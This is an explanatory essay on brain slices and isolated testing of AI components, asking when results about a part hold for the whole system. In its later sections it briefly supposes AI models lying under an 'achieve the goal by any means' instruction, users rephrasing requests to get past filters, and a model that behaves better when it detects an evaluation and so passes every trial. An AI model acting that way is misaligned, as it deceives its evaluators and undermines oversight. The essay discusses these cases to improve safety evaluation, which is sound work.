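# Brain slices and isolated AI components: when tests of a part hold for the whole system

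## What brain slices and component tests isolate

A brain slice is a piece of brain tissue, usually 0.1 to 0.5 mm thick, that a neuroscientist cuts from an animal and keeps alive in a dish for some hours. Experimenters can control the circuit in a slice in ways they rarely can in an intact animal. People who evaluate AI systems do something similar when they test one part of a product, such as the language model behind a chatbot, without the software, instructions and people that surround it in use. Both groups usually want to learn about the whole system from the part they test.

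### Neurons, synapses and action potentials

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends signals along a fibre called the axon. The signal on the axon is a brief electrical pulse called the action potential. It starts when the voltage across the cell's membrane rises far enough to open sodium channels near the base of the axon, and travels from there to the axon's endings.

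Each ending meets another cell at a junction called a synapse. In *Approaches and Limitations in the Investigation of Synaptic Transmission and Plasticity*, Glasgow, McPhedrain and colleagues (2019) describe how a signal crosses it. The pulse lets calcium into the ending, which causes small packets to release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into a gap about 20 nanometres wide. Receptors on the far side bind the transmitter and change the receiving cell's voltage. Glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, makes that cell more likely to fire, and GABA, the main inhibitory one, makes it less likely to.

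A simple model gives the strength of the response as

I = N × Pr × Q

where N is the number of packets ready to go, Pr the probability that a packet is released, and Q the response to a single packet. More calcium in the fluid around the cells raises Pr. So an experimenter who mixes that fluid has fixed part of the answer before measuring anything.

### From the animal to the electrode

*Horizontal Hippocampal Slices of the Mouse Brain* (2020) is a laboratory protocol for slicing the hippocampus, a structure the brain needs to form new memories. The experimenter anaesthetises a mouse two to six weeks old, pinches its paw to check that no reflex remains, decapitates it, opens the skull and lifts the brain out with a spatula. The protocol's most critical requirement is to get the brain into an ice-cold, half-frozen sugar solution within 1 to 1.5 minutes of decapitation.

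Researchers have to prepare slices quickly because neurons deprived of oxygen release glutamate, which drives sodium and calcium into neighbouring neurons. The cells then swell and may die, as Varela, Llano and Theyel explain in *An Introduction to In Vitro Slice Approaches* (2011). Cooling the tissue reduces its demand for energy, and replacing ordinary salt in the solution with sucrose leaves less sodium to enter the cells.

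Next the experimenter separates the two halves of the brain, glues them to a plate and slices them with a vibratome, a machine whose razor blade vibrates 85 times a second as it moves forward at 0.08 mm a second. One mouse yields eight to twelve slices, each 0.3 mm thick. The angle matters because a horizontal cut keeps intact the bundle of fibres that carries signals to the hippocampus from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, while many other angles would cut through it.

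The slices then rest for an hour at 32 °C and at least another half hour at room temperature. According to Varela and colleagues, their energy supplies are lowest just after cutting and take two to four hours to settle, with most of the recovery in the first hour.

The experimenter records from the slice in a bath of artificial fluid similar to the fluid that surrounds the brain. The bath contains fixed amounts of sodium, potassium, calcium, magnesium, phosphate, bicarbonate and glucose, and a gas mixture of 95% oxygen and 5% carbon dioxide bubbles through it. The experimenter lowers two electrodes, 0.10 to 0.15 mm apart, onto the same bundle of fibres. One delivers a pulse of current lasting 0.1 milliseconds, and the other, a fine glass pipette filled with bath fluid, records the summed response of nearby synapses. The experimenter finds the slice's largest response, sets the current to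 produce half of it, and repeats the pulse every 30 seconds for 20 to 40 minutes.

If the baseline holds steady, the main experiment can start. A common experiment tests for long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of synapses after intense use, which many neuroscientists regard as part of the basis of memory. The protocol induces LTP with four one-second bursts of 100 pulses per second, five minutes apart. It also adds bicuculline, a drug that blocks GABA's inhibition, starting ten minutes before the bursts. The drug further isolates the synapse, which slicing had already cut off from the rest of the brain.

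### What the cut keeps and what it removes

Neurons in a slice keep their shape, their ion channels and most of their connections to nearby neurons. Khurana and Li (2013), in *Baptisms of fire or death knells for acute-slice physiology*, defend the method by arguing that slices are still the best way to study ion channels and transporters in a near-native state, as well as the computations of single neurons. Slices also preserve some of the activity of groups of cells. Those from cortex, hippocampus and thalamus can produce some of the slow rhythms that researchers record in vivo (in a living animal with an intact brain).

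Slicing cuts some of the connections between nearby cells. *Determinants of functional synaptic connectivity among amygdala-projecting prefrontal cortical neurons* cites anatomical simulations that suggest at least 60% of the contacts between nearby cells remain in a slice 0.3 mm thick. Because slicing can remove connections but not create them, *Synaptic connectivity to L2/3 of primary visual cortex*, a mapping study of the mouse brain, treats the connection rates it measured in slices as lower bounds for the living animal.

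The losses are larger, and of several kinds:

- Long-range inputs and outputs. The blade severs the fibres that arrive from distant cortex and from the thalamus, the relay for most of the senses. With them goes the natural pattern of input, as *Standardized protocol for plasticity assessment in the aging mouse neocortex* points out.
- Neuromodulators. These are chemicals that change how whole regions respond, depending on whether the animal is, say, alert or asleep. Many come from small clusters of cells elsewhere in the brain, which the cut disconnects, and laboratories do not routinely put substitutes in the bath.
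- Blood supply. The capillaries no longer work, so oxygen has to soak in from the bath. When the bath flows too slowly, cells 0.15 mm down run short of it.
- Ongoing activity. Neurons in a slice receive far fewer spontaneous signals. This matters for studies of learning in particular, because the strength of a synapse depends on how much it has fired before.
- Behaviour. There is no animal left to see, move or remember. *Tonic activin signaling shapes cellular and synaptic properties of CA1 neurons*, a study of hippocampal slices, calls causal links from slice recordings to behaviour "notoriously difficult to establish" and largely refrains from drawing them.

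The blade also injures tissue to a depth of at least 0.05 mm on each face of the slice. In a slice 0.3 mm thick, that is at least a third of the tissue, so experimenters look for healthy cells deeper in.

The method of preparation also affects which cells survive. Chan, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory GABAergic Neuron Loss due to Oxidative Damage*, prepared slices from adult rats in four ways. They either decapitated the anaesthetised animal straight away or first flushed its blood vessels with cold solution through the heart, and they used either an ordinary salt solution or one based on sucrose. Flushing with the sucrose solution left about 424 GABA-containing cells per square millimetre of entorhinal cortex, compared with 152 after decapitation with the ordinary solution. The total neuron count differed by only a third between these two methods. Slices that kept more inhibitory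 cells were also harder to push into seizure-like activity. A laboratory that studies epilepsy in slices could therefore mistake an effect of its cutting method for a property of the brain. All four groups were slices, so the counts allow the methods to be compared but don't show how many cells even the gentlest one loses.

Researchers accept these drawbacks mainly because slices give them more control. With no heartbeat or breathing to shake the tissue, an electrode can stay in or beside one cell for a long time, and the experimenter can place it by eye under a microscope. Drugs reach the cells directly, at a known concentration, because the blood-brain barrier is no longer in the way. The animal needs an anaesthetic only before its death, so the recording itself can run without one, whereas many experiments in living animals have to measure a drugged brain. Researchers can now also record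 from single neurons in the intact brain using advanced microscopes. Glasgow and colleagues note that this keeps the full network connected but gives the experimenter less control over the fluid around the cells.

### How researchers learned where to cut

Biochemists used brain slices to study metabolism in the 1930s. In the 1950s and 1960s, the British biochemist Henry McIlwain and his group began using them for electrical recording. In 1957 Choh-Luh Li and McIlwain reported that neurons in slices held a resting voltage similar to that in living animals, which was good evidence that the cells were reasonably healthy. In 1966 Chosaburo Yamamoto and McIlwain published recordings from slices of the piriform cortex, a region that handles smell, showing that its pathways still responded to electrical stimulation.

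Researchers took longer to find a way to keep slices of the hippocampus working. Per Andersen, a physiologist in Oslo, had tried for years to keep pieces of it alive, including slabs from hibernating hedgehogs. McIlwain's cuts ran parallel to the brain's surface and would probably have sliced through the hippocampal neurons themselves. Andersen recounts in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* that the answer came from experiments on whole rabbits. He and his colleagues stimulated four excitatory pathways and found that all of them ran nearly crosswise to the long axis of the hippocampus. A crosswise, or transverse, slice should therefore contain a working stretch of the circuit.

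Andersen's colleague Knut Skrede went to London to learn the technique from Chris Richards, a former pupil of McIlwain. In 1971 Skrede and Rolf Westgaard published the first report on the transverse hippocampal slice. The slice showed the electrical responses that the group knew from intact animals, and by 1975 researchers in the same laboratory had produced long-term potentiation (LTP) in it.

Andersen's group studied the intact brain first, so it knew where to cut and could tell that the slice worked by comparing it with recordings from whole animals. The match was still approximate. Andersen complained that some readers treated the crosswise strips as isolated units, when his own measurements had shown excitation spreading to either side.

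### The parts of an AI system

The AI systems relevant here are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The network's "neurons" are numbers, and the comparison with brain slices does not depend on their resembling living cells.

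Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, and then train it further to answer in ways that people prefer. One common method starts with people who compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The usual fitting rule turns two scores into the chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

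P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In the next stage of training, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A finished product contains more than the model. The company that runs it usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. Many products also let the model make tool calls. A tool call is output in a fixed format, such as a database name and a query, that outside software recognises and carries out. The software then adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. This lets a model that only produces text send an email or run a program. The product may also include a memory of earlier conversations, filters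 that block certain requests or answers, other models that check the work, and people who approve the riskier steps.

A component is any part of a system that an evaluator can test alone. Its context is everything outside it that can change its behaviour, and the two together make up the assembled system. An isolated test measures the component with some or all of that context missing.

To test a reward model on its own, an evaluator takes a fixed set of prompts, each with two answers, one known to be better, and counts how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. The test leaves out the policy, which in training would generate new answers and shift towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that the fixed set does not contain.

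Another test gives a list of harmful requests to a chat model that has no tools and records how often the model refuses. The full product could be safer or less safe than the result suggests. A filter might block an answer that the model gives when tested alone, and a tool might let the model carry out something it could only describe in the test.

The third happens inside the network. Researchers pick a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and a circuit, a small group of the network's parts that they think produces it. They ablate everything else, which means replacing its activity with zero or an average, and check whether the behaviour remains. This is the closest to cutting a brain slice, but researchers can undo it by restoring the original activity exactly, then run the same input again.

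That exactness also holds for the other two tests. An evaluator can test a copy of the product's model with identical weights, whereas preparing a brain slice deprives neurons of oxygen and cuts the tissue with a razor. So when a chat model behaves differently in the product, damage to the model is unlikely to be the reason, and the evaluator can look for one in the context.

Suppose a synapse in a brain slice doubles its response after a burst of pulses, or a reward model picks the better answer in nine pairs out of ten. Even if the measurement is correct, researchers still have to work out what it implies for the same synapse in an awake animal, or the same reward model during a training run. The two fields have largely worked on this problem separately, so whether lessons from one apply to the other also needs testing.

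## When findings about a part hold for the whole

An evaluator who assumes that a component behaves the same in the assembled system as in an isolated test makes a mistake of this size:

transfer error = B(component, real context) − B(component, test context)

Here B is whatever behaviour the evaluator measures. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests alone and 80% in the product, the transfer error is −15 percentage points, no matter how carefully the model was tested alone. An evaluator who has run only the isolated test knows the second term but not the first, and so needs some other reason to think the gap is small, or at least to know whether it is positive or negative.

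### Weak links between parts

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic reason why findings about a part can hold for the whole. It describes "nearly decomposable" systems, whose parts fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak ones between groups. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on their aggregate behavior but little on the details.

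Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the temperature difference between two cubicles in a room halves every hour, and the difference between two rooms halves every day. After six hours, less than 2% of the first difference remains, but 84% of the second. An experimenter who sealed off one room for those six hours would therefore get its behaviour roughly right. Over a week the result would be wrong, because the sealed room would keep its own average temperature, while an unsealed room would drift to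 the building's average.

The general version uses a table of coefficients for how strongly each part affects each other part. Sorting the parts by group puts the large coefficients in square blocks along the table's diagonal, and every coefficient outside the blocks is smaller than a small number ε. The smaller ε is, the better and longer isolation works.

Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems have this property, but he argued that evolution tends to produce them anyway. He illustrated this with a parable about two watchmakers. Tempus assembles each watch of 1,000 parts in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then combines them into larger units, ten at a time. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Evolution is also subject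 to interruptions, so the complex things it produces should mostly consist of stable units.

The biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt saw a gap in this argument. A system may start as an assembly of independent units, but units that live together can specialise and adapt to each other until none of them works alone. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy were once free-living organisms. Wimsatt proposed measuring decomposability as the strength of interactions within the parts relative to those between them. Simon's idea can then be checked case by case, but we can no longer assume that it holds for most natural systems.

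Brains are a hard case because, as Simon noted, nerve cells carry strong and very specific interactions over long distances, as telephone wires do. In most physical and biological systems, things that interact strongly sit close together. Cutting a slice of tissue 0.3 mm thick separates cells by distance, so it can sever strong connections as easily as weak ones. Andersen's group did well with the hippocampus because it had first worked out which way the strong connections ran.

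AI products can mislead in a similar way. A model and its tools can seem largely separate because they often exchange only a few lines of text, but one line, such as a search result or an error message, can change everything the model writes afterwards.

### Parts that change with their surroundings

The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how biologists use Simon's idea. Biologists split what a system does into a few simpler tasks, which Bechtel and Richardson call decomposition, and then look for the part that performs each task, which they call localization. Both steps assume that the parts interact little. Bechtel and Richardson defend this assumption as a starting point because people can't reason about many interacting variables at once. They also think researchers often learn more when the assumption fails than when it holds.

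Inferring a part's role in the whole system from a test can fail in ways that are hard to spot. The psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a resistor may make a radio hum, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress hum.

Bechtel and Richardson also distinguish component systems from integrated systems. In a component system, each part's behaviour comes from its own make-up, and the organisation of the whole determines only how the parts' outputs combine. An isolated test therefore measures what the part does in the whole, though the researcher still has to work out how the outputs combine. In an integrated system, feedback from other parts helps determine what each part does, so a researcher who isolates a part may measure something it never does in the intact system. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, addresses their challenge that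 such pathways lack the modular structure biochemists assume when they analyse isolated parts.

Some philosophers think that brains are too integrated to be explained by studying their parts separately. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that systems neuroscience already contains good explanations that use neither decomposition nor localization. These explain a capacity by the shape of the whole network and its activity over time. If they are right, some results about a part cannot carry over to the intact system, because no part of that system does the job in question.

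Burnston replies in *Getting over Atomism* that this defeats only the version of decomposition in which each part has a single job that researchers can describe almost without mentioning the rest of the system. In the version Burnston prefers, a part can have different jobs in different contexts, and researchers need only say what it does in each one. The example is MT, a region of visual cortex that textbooks describe as an area for motion. Yet 94% of its cells respond to both motion and depth, and its activity predicts animals' judgements of both. A laboratory that showed its animals only flat moving patterns would conclude that MT is a motion area, and would be correct about that context.

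Under Burnston's reply, evaluators have to label each finding about a part with the context it came from. The bath that holds a brain slice is one such context, and a chat window with no tools is another.

Burnston accepts that researchers will have to keep amending such findings as they try new contexts. Cell biologists already work somewhat like this, according to *Constraint-based reasoning in cell biology* (2024). They first establish where in the cell a process happens and use that to guide how they take it apart, to avoid describing molecules well but leaving them "orphaned" from their functions.

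### When two additions interact

If a component's behaviour depends on its context, an evaluator might hope to add the context back one piece at a time and sum the effects. That works only if the pieces don't interact. Take an invented example, in which an evaluator counts how often a model commits an unsafe act in four set-ups:

| Set-up | Symbol | Unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Y00 | 2% |
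| With tools | Y10 | 12% |
| With memory | Y01 | 3% |
| With tools and memory | Y11 | 40% |

Tools add 10 points and memory adds 1, so addition predicts 2 + 10 + 1 = 13% for the full system. The interaction term is the difference between the real figure and that prediction:

Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00 = 40 − 12 − 3 + 2 = 27 points

The test on the model alone has a transfer error of 38 points, 27 of which come from the interaction. One possible cause is that memory keeps a password from an earlier conversation, which is harmless until the model also has a tool that accepts passwords.

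The size of an interaction depends on how the evaluator expects separate effects to combine. If they multiply, tools multiply the rate by 6 and memory multiplies it by 1.5, which predicts 18% and leaves 22 points unexplained. The interaction is also harder to measure than the individual rates, because it combines the sampling error of all four. With 500 trials per set-up, the 95% margin of error on the 27-point interaction is about 5.5 points either way.

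The number of combinations is a bigger obstacle. A product with ten optional parts has 1,024 possible set-ups, but it takes only 11 tests to cover the bare model and the model with each part added alone. Similarly, geneticists need ten numbers to describe ten genes with two variants each if the genes are inherited independently, and 1,023 if they aren't.

In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, a paper on predicting the effects of social policies, Khosrowi (2019) writes the effect of an intervention as β + γW. W is a feature of the setting, such as teacher quality in a school that reduces its class sizes, and γ is the interaction, the amount by which each unit of W changes the effect. Economists often measure W in the new place and adjust their prediction. Khosrowi objects that γ may also differ there, or the causal chain may have a different shape, and adjusting for W corrects for neither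 difference. For example, extra teaching might help pupils in one school but harm them in another where classmates look down on those who need it.

### The extrapolator's circle

To show that such differences don't matter, a researcher seems to need to know how the component behaves in the real context, but that knowledge would make the isolated test unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in the book *Across the Boundaries*. Trott reviews the book with research on language models in mind in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

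One response is to assume that a result carries over unless somebody has a reason to doubt it, but Trott finds this unsatisfying because people who know little about either setting will have few reasons for doubt. The inference would therefore seem most justified when people know least.

Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the setting they can study, then compare it with the target only at the steps where an important difference is likely. Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. In tests it had caused cancer in rats but not in mice, and nobody could ethically give it to people to find out which animal they resembled. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too.

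Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second stage, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. A characteristic mutation also appeared in both living rats and human cells in a dish. Rats were therefore a better guide than mice to the poison's effects in humans.

The method saves effort if every route from cause to outcome passes through one late step. If changing the cause affects that step in both the isolated part and the whole system, differences in earlier steps can't have blocked the effect, so the researcher doesn't need to examine them.

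The aflatoxin case is awkward to apply to brain slices because part of it compared human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, so both the species and the setting differed. Trott notes that a sceptic would also want rat cells in a dish. Steel's argument from rats to people therefore depends on a second inference, from the dish to the body, which needs its own support.

Khosrowi objects more broadly that process tracing helps to explain effects that have already happened but is much weaker at predicting the effects of something new, at least from the statistical records that economists prefer. Suppose that free mosquito nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do the same in another, where people might use them for fishing. If nobody has handed out nets there, the government can't tell from the region's records whether residents would hang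 them up. It could find out by handing some out, but extrapolation was meant to make that direct test unnecessary.

Khosrowi's partial answer is to gather other kinds of evidence. Researchers can expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask residents what they would do with a net. This can reveal an important difference in advance, though it won't give the size of the effect.

An unreleased AI product is like the second region, because no one has records of its use. Unlike the government, however, its developers can usually assemble the product and test it privately, so they can often escape the circle by paying for those tests. The circle remains for conditions they can't stage, such as months of accumulated memory or the ingenuity of a million users.

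### Whether, how often and never

How much support an isolated test gives also depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. In 1996 Strand, Fjelland and Flatmark examined this for a method called nuclear run-off. Biochemists remove the nuclei from cells, let the enzymes already copying a gene continue in a tube, and measure how much they produce. Strand and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify treating the result as the rate in a living cell. It could justify a qualitative conclusion, such as that a treatment makes the gene more active, if that was the best explanation of the result. The evidence for such a conclusion was stronger if the biochemists had treated the living animal first and then found a clear effect in the tube. Strand and colleagues thought that numbers from isolated tests apply to the living system mainly when the experiment measures how much of a substance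 is present, rather than what it does.

Even with this advice, the best explanation anyone has thought of can still be wrong, because the dish may lack something that nobody considered. *Evaluation of in vitro neuronal platforms as surrogates* compared laboratory models of cortex with the cortex of living animals and found different responses to the anaesthetic ketamine. Part of the difference may be explained by the body's ability to turn ketamine into other compounds, some of which counteract it, which the laboratory models can't do. To address this weakness, Strand and colleagues suggest collecting more evidence and creating further experimental differences. Here an experimenter could add the missing compounds to the dish and see whether the responses converge.

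The most modest conclusion is that a behaviour can occur. One clear observation proves this for the tested component, and isolation is most useful for conclusions of this kind. *Organotypic Brain Slice Cultures*, a review of slices kept alive for longer periods, describes them as able to provide a proof of principle, which researchers must then confirm in the animal.

Even this conclusion can fail for the whole system if the test setting created the behaviour. Companies use slices of rat hippocampus to check whether new drugs might cause seizures. *In vitro Models for Seizure-Liability Testing Using Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells* explains that these tests typically change the ions in the bath to bring on seizure-like activity. The activity is real, but on its own it shows only what the tissue can do in that fluid. An evaluator who instructs a model to reach its goal by any means, and then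 sees it lie, has a similar problem. The model can lie under that instruction, but the evaluator still has to show that something in ordinary use would have the same effect.

A claim about how often a behaviour occurs needs more evidence, because the rate in use is an average over all the contexts that arise. Suppose the model in the invented example runs alone in 90% of sessions and with both tools and memory in the other 10%. Its overall rate of unsafe acts is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, nearly three times the rate in isolation. The evaluator needs the rate in each context and each context's share of sessions to calculate this, and the isolated test provides only the 2% rate.

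The claim that something will not occur is the hardest to support. If a model commits no unsafe act in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate in that test could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a product that handles a million requests a day would produce about 3,000 unsafe acts daily. This calculation assumes that the product's requests and context match the test's, which more trials in the same setting cannot check.

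Testing a part in isolation can support a claim that the whole system will not do something, if the part controls the only route to that outcome. If every email a system sends must pass through one permission check, engineers can learn a great deal by testing that check alone. They still have to examine the assembled system to confirm that no other route exists. Isolation can also give a bound if it shifts the measurement in a known direction. For instance, the connection rates found in brain slices are minimums for the living animal. Evaluators seldom know the direction for AI systems, because a tool or a filter can shift a model's behaviour either way.

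Transfer errors also differ in how much they harm a decision. An error of size gives the wrong amount, such as 2% when the real figure is 5%. An error of rank puts components in the wrong order. Suppose model A commits unsafe acts in 2% of trials alone and 12% with tools, while model B goes from 3% to 8%. A company that chose by the isolated test would pick A, the less safe product. The order reverses because A's rate rises by 10 points and B's by 5, and that difference is larger than A's 1-point lead in the isolated test. If both rates had risen by 10 points, the company would have underestimated the risk but still chosen the safer model.

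An error of sign occurs when a test of the part gets the direction of a change's effect wrong. A new round of safety training might reduce unsafe acts from 2% to 1% when the model is tested alone, but raise them from 12% to 15% when it has tools. Developers who relied on the isolated test would then make the product less safe while believing they had improved it.

### Four differences between slices and AI components

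Most of this theory comes from biology and the social sciences. AI components differ from brain slices in at least four ways that should affect how well the theory applies, and each difference leads to a testable prediction.

Evaluators can copy a digital component and put it back exactly as it was. They can run the same model with tools, with memory, with both and with neither, and measure directly how tools and memory interact. A neuroscientist can't return a slice to the animal, and usually has to compare different cells from different animals. Disagreements about whether a finding about a part holds for the whole should therefore be easier to settle in AI than in neuroscience. This advantage covers only the parts that evaluators can copy, which excludes people, because evaluators can't erase a person's memory of a conversation before running it again.

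Taking a model out of a product does not damage it, so if evaluators restore every relevant part of the context, its original behaviour should return in full, apart from randomness in how it picks its words. Cutting a brain slice injures or kills some of the cells, so the slice's original behaviour may not fully return even when the experimenter has replaced every missing chemical and input. An incomplete return is therefore better evidence of missing context in a model than in a slice.

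The other two differences make transfer harder. Developers may train other parts of an AI system against the component, as when they train a policy on a reward model's scores. Users can have a similar effect by rephrasing a request until it gets past a filter. The context then changes in response to the component, in ways that tend to expose its mistakes. Brain cells also adapt to one another, but nothing in a slice experiment searches for the inputs that a synapse handles worst. So the transfer error of an AI component should grow as training or use continues, mostly in the harmful direction.

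Steel discusses a social version of this problem, in which an intervention changes the system researchers had understood. An irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year, and at first nearly everyone gained. Landowners then found that, on the tighter schedule, renting harvesting machines was better than hiring their poorer neighbours, whose wages fell. A correct account of the village before the project would not have been enough to predict this.

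Finally, a model may respond to signs that it is being tested, whereas a synapse reacts to the fluid around it but not to the experiment itself. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like an evaluation, its transfer error should shrink as the test becomes more like real use, even if the task stays the same. Repeating an obvious test thousands of times would only measure the model's test behaviour more precisely. Claims that a behaviour will not occur are most at risk, because a model that holds back whenever it detects a test could pass every trial.

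## The same neurons measured in slices and in living animals

Few researchers have measured transfer errors for neurons directly, because it is hard to keep an electrode on a cell in a living, moving brain. The studies below compare the same type of cell or connection in slices and in living animals, but none followed an individual cell from the animal into the slice.

### Pyramidal cells in awake mice

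Fernandez, Rahsepar and White (2018), in *Differences in the Electrophysiological Properties of Mouse Somatosensory Layer 2/3 Neurons*, recorded from pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in layer 2/3, near the surface of the region that processes touch. They recorded from 22 cells in awake mice that sat quietly with their heads fixed, and from 11 cells in slices. They used mice of the same breed and age for both, recorded at similar depths, and kept the slices at 35 to 36 °C, close to body temperature.

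The first two columns of numbers below give the averages for the two settings. The last column comes from a later test on eight more slice cells, to which the team added an artificial leak.

| Property | Slices | Awake mice | Slices, before and after added leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input resistance (megaohms) | 238 | 84 | 142 → 70 |
| Spike width at half height (ms) | 0.71 | 1.82 | 0.77 → 0.91 |
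| Voltage at which a spike starts (mV) | −51.5 | −41.6 | −51.5 → −46.7 |
| Extra spikes per second for each extra picoamp | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 → 0.07 |
| Lowest firing rate (spikes per second) | 13.9 | 3.7 | 11.5 → 26.1 |
| Adaptation (see below) | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.012 → 0.007 |

Input resistance is the voltage change that a given current produces. By Ohm's law, a current of 25 picoamps would shift the voltage of the average slice cell by about 6 millivolts and that of the average cell in vivo by about 2. Slice cells also start to fire at a lower voltage. Given both differences, it would take roughly 100 picoamps to bring a slice cell from rest to its firing threshold, and about 340 for a cell in vivo. This estimate is crude because resistance changes with voltage, but the neurons in a model of the cortex built on the slice figures would clearly be far too excitable.

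Adaptation is the slowing of a neuron's firing during a steady current. Fernandez and colleagues divided the firing rate at the end of a half-second pulse of current by the rate at the start, and measured how much this ratio fell for each extra spike per second. The drop was about three times as large in living animals as in slices.

### Testing the usual explanation

Neuroscientists often attribute such differences to background activity. In a living brain, other neurons constantly activate a cell's synapses, which opens channels in its membrane, making it leakier and lowering its resistance. If slice cells differed only in lacking this leak, researchers could add it to a slice cell, or to a computer model of one, and recover the behaviour seen in the living brain.

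Fernandez and colleagues tried this with a technique called dynamic clamp. A computer reads the cell's voltage V, works out the current that would flow through an extra leak, and makes the electrode supply that current at once:

I = g × (V − E)

Here g is the size of the leak, and E is the voltage at which no current flows through it. The team set E at −65 millivolts and chose g for each cell to halve that cell's resistance.

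The leak, the standard correction for slice cells, moved the firing threshold about halfway to its in vivo value but closed only 13% of the gap in spike width. Adaptation did not change significantly. The lowest firing rate moved further from the in vivo value. It rose to 26 spikes per second, while cells in vivo could fire at fewer than 4.

The second test removed background activity in awake mice. The team released tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons firing by blocking their sodium channels, near five cells. The cells' voltage fluctuations shrank by almost 90%, which showed that the poison had silenced their inputs. But the cells' resistance rose only from 131 to 147 megaohms. Leakiness, or conductance, is one divided by resistance, so background activity had contributed about 0.8 nanosiemens. The difference between the averages for slices and awake mice is about 7.7 nanosiemens,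 nearly ten times as much.

Each test has a weakness. Bar-Yehuda and Korngreen (2007), in *Cellular and Network Contributions to Excitability of Layer 5 Neocortical Pyramidal Neurons*, point out that dynamic clamp adds a leak only at the electrode, whereas real synapses are spread over the cell's branches. Tetrodotoxin avoids this problem by silencing the real synapses, but slow-acting neuromodulators may have outlasted the few minutes of the test. The mice were also resting, and background activity may matter more in an animal that is exploring. It may also matter more in deeper layers of cortex, where other researchers have measured much larger effects in cats.

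The size of the resistance gap is also less certain than it appears in the table. The slice cells in the dynamic clamp test and the in vivo cells in the tetrodotoxin test started at almost the same resistance, 142 and 131 megaohms. Both groups were small, and the team measured them near their resting voltage rather than across a range of voltages. Spike width was more consistent, at 0.71 and 0.77 milliseconds in the two groups of slice cells.

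The difference in spike width may partly reflect the recording method, however. Access resistance, the resistance between the electrode and the inside of the cell, averaged about 48 megaohms in vivo and 27 in slices. Higher access resistance blurs fast signals and can make spikes look wider. The team compensated for this electronically, but some blurring may have remained. If, hypothetically, 5 picofarads of stray capacitance had gone uncorrected in both settings, the time constant of the blur would have been 0.24 milliseconds in vivo and 0.14 in slices, which is too short to add 1.1 milliseconds to a spike. Earlier in vivo recordings found spikes that were narrower than these but still wider than in slices, so spikes do seem to be wider in vivo, though the measured size of the difference seems unreliable. Access resistance is less of a concern for input resistance, because any uncorrected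 part would have raised the measured values, and the in vivo values were lower than those in slices.

If background activity isn't the cause, something else about the living brain must change the cells. Fernandez and colleagues think neuromodulators are the most plausible candidate, but also mention gene expression and the ions around the cell. Bar-Yehuda and Korngreen showed that ions can have such an effect. When they raised the potassium and lowered the calcium and magnesium around pyramidal cells in slices from young rats, input resistance fell from 55 to 41 megaohms. It stayed at 41 when they blocked the synapses, so the change in ions must have acted on the cells directly.

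### Matching effects with different causes

In *Adaptation in the Visual Cortex*, Descalzo, Gallego and Sanchez-Vives (2014) found a closer match between adaptation in slices and in living animals. They injected current into neurons for 20 seconds, either steadily or in waves that rose and fell twice a second, and compared the firing in the last half-second with that in the first. Under steady current, firing fell to 40% of its initial rate in slices and 42% in living animals. Under the waves, it fell to 67% in slices and 69% in living animals.

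This does not contradict Fernandez and colleagues, whose pulses lasted only half a second. Descalzo and colleagues averaged over the first half-second to get their starting rate, so their measure leaves out any adaptation during that time. Fast adaptation could differ between slices and living animals while slow adaptation is the same in both.

A second measure from the same experiment matched for only one of the two stimuli. After long firing, a neuron's voltage dips below its resting level for half a minute or so, which makes the neuron harder to excite. After the waves of current, the dip averaged 8.5 millivolts in slices and 8.7 in vivo. After the steady current, it averaged 6.4 in slices and only 1.9 in vivo. (The paper's discussion section reverses which stimulus matched, but these are the averages in its results.)

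We can't conclude that slicing caused that gap, because the slices came from ferrets and the in vivo recordings from anaesthetised cats. The cat neurons could also come from any layer, and they fired about twice as many spikes under steady current. Any of these differences could have changed the dip. The match in adaptation is more informative because it held despite them, although several errors could also have cancelled out.

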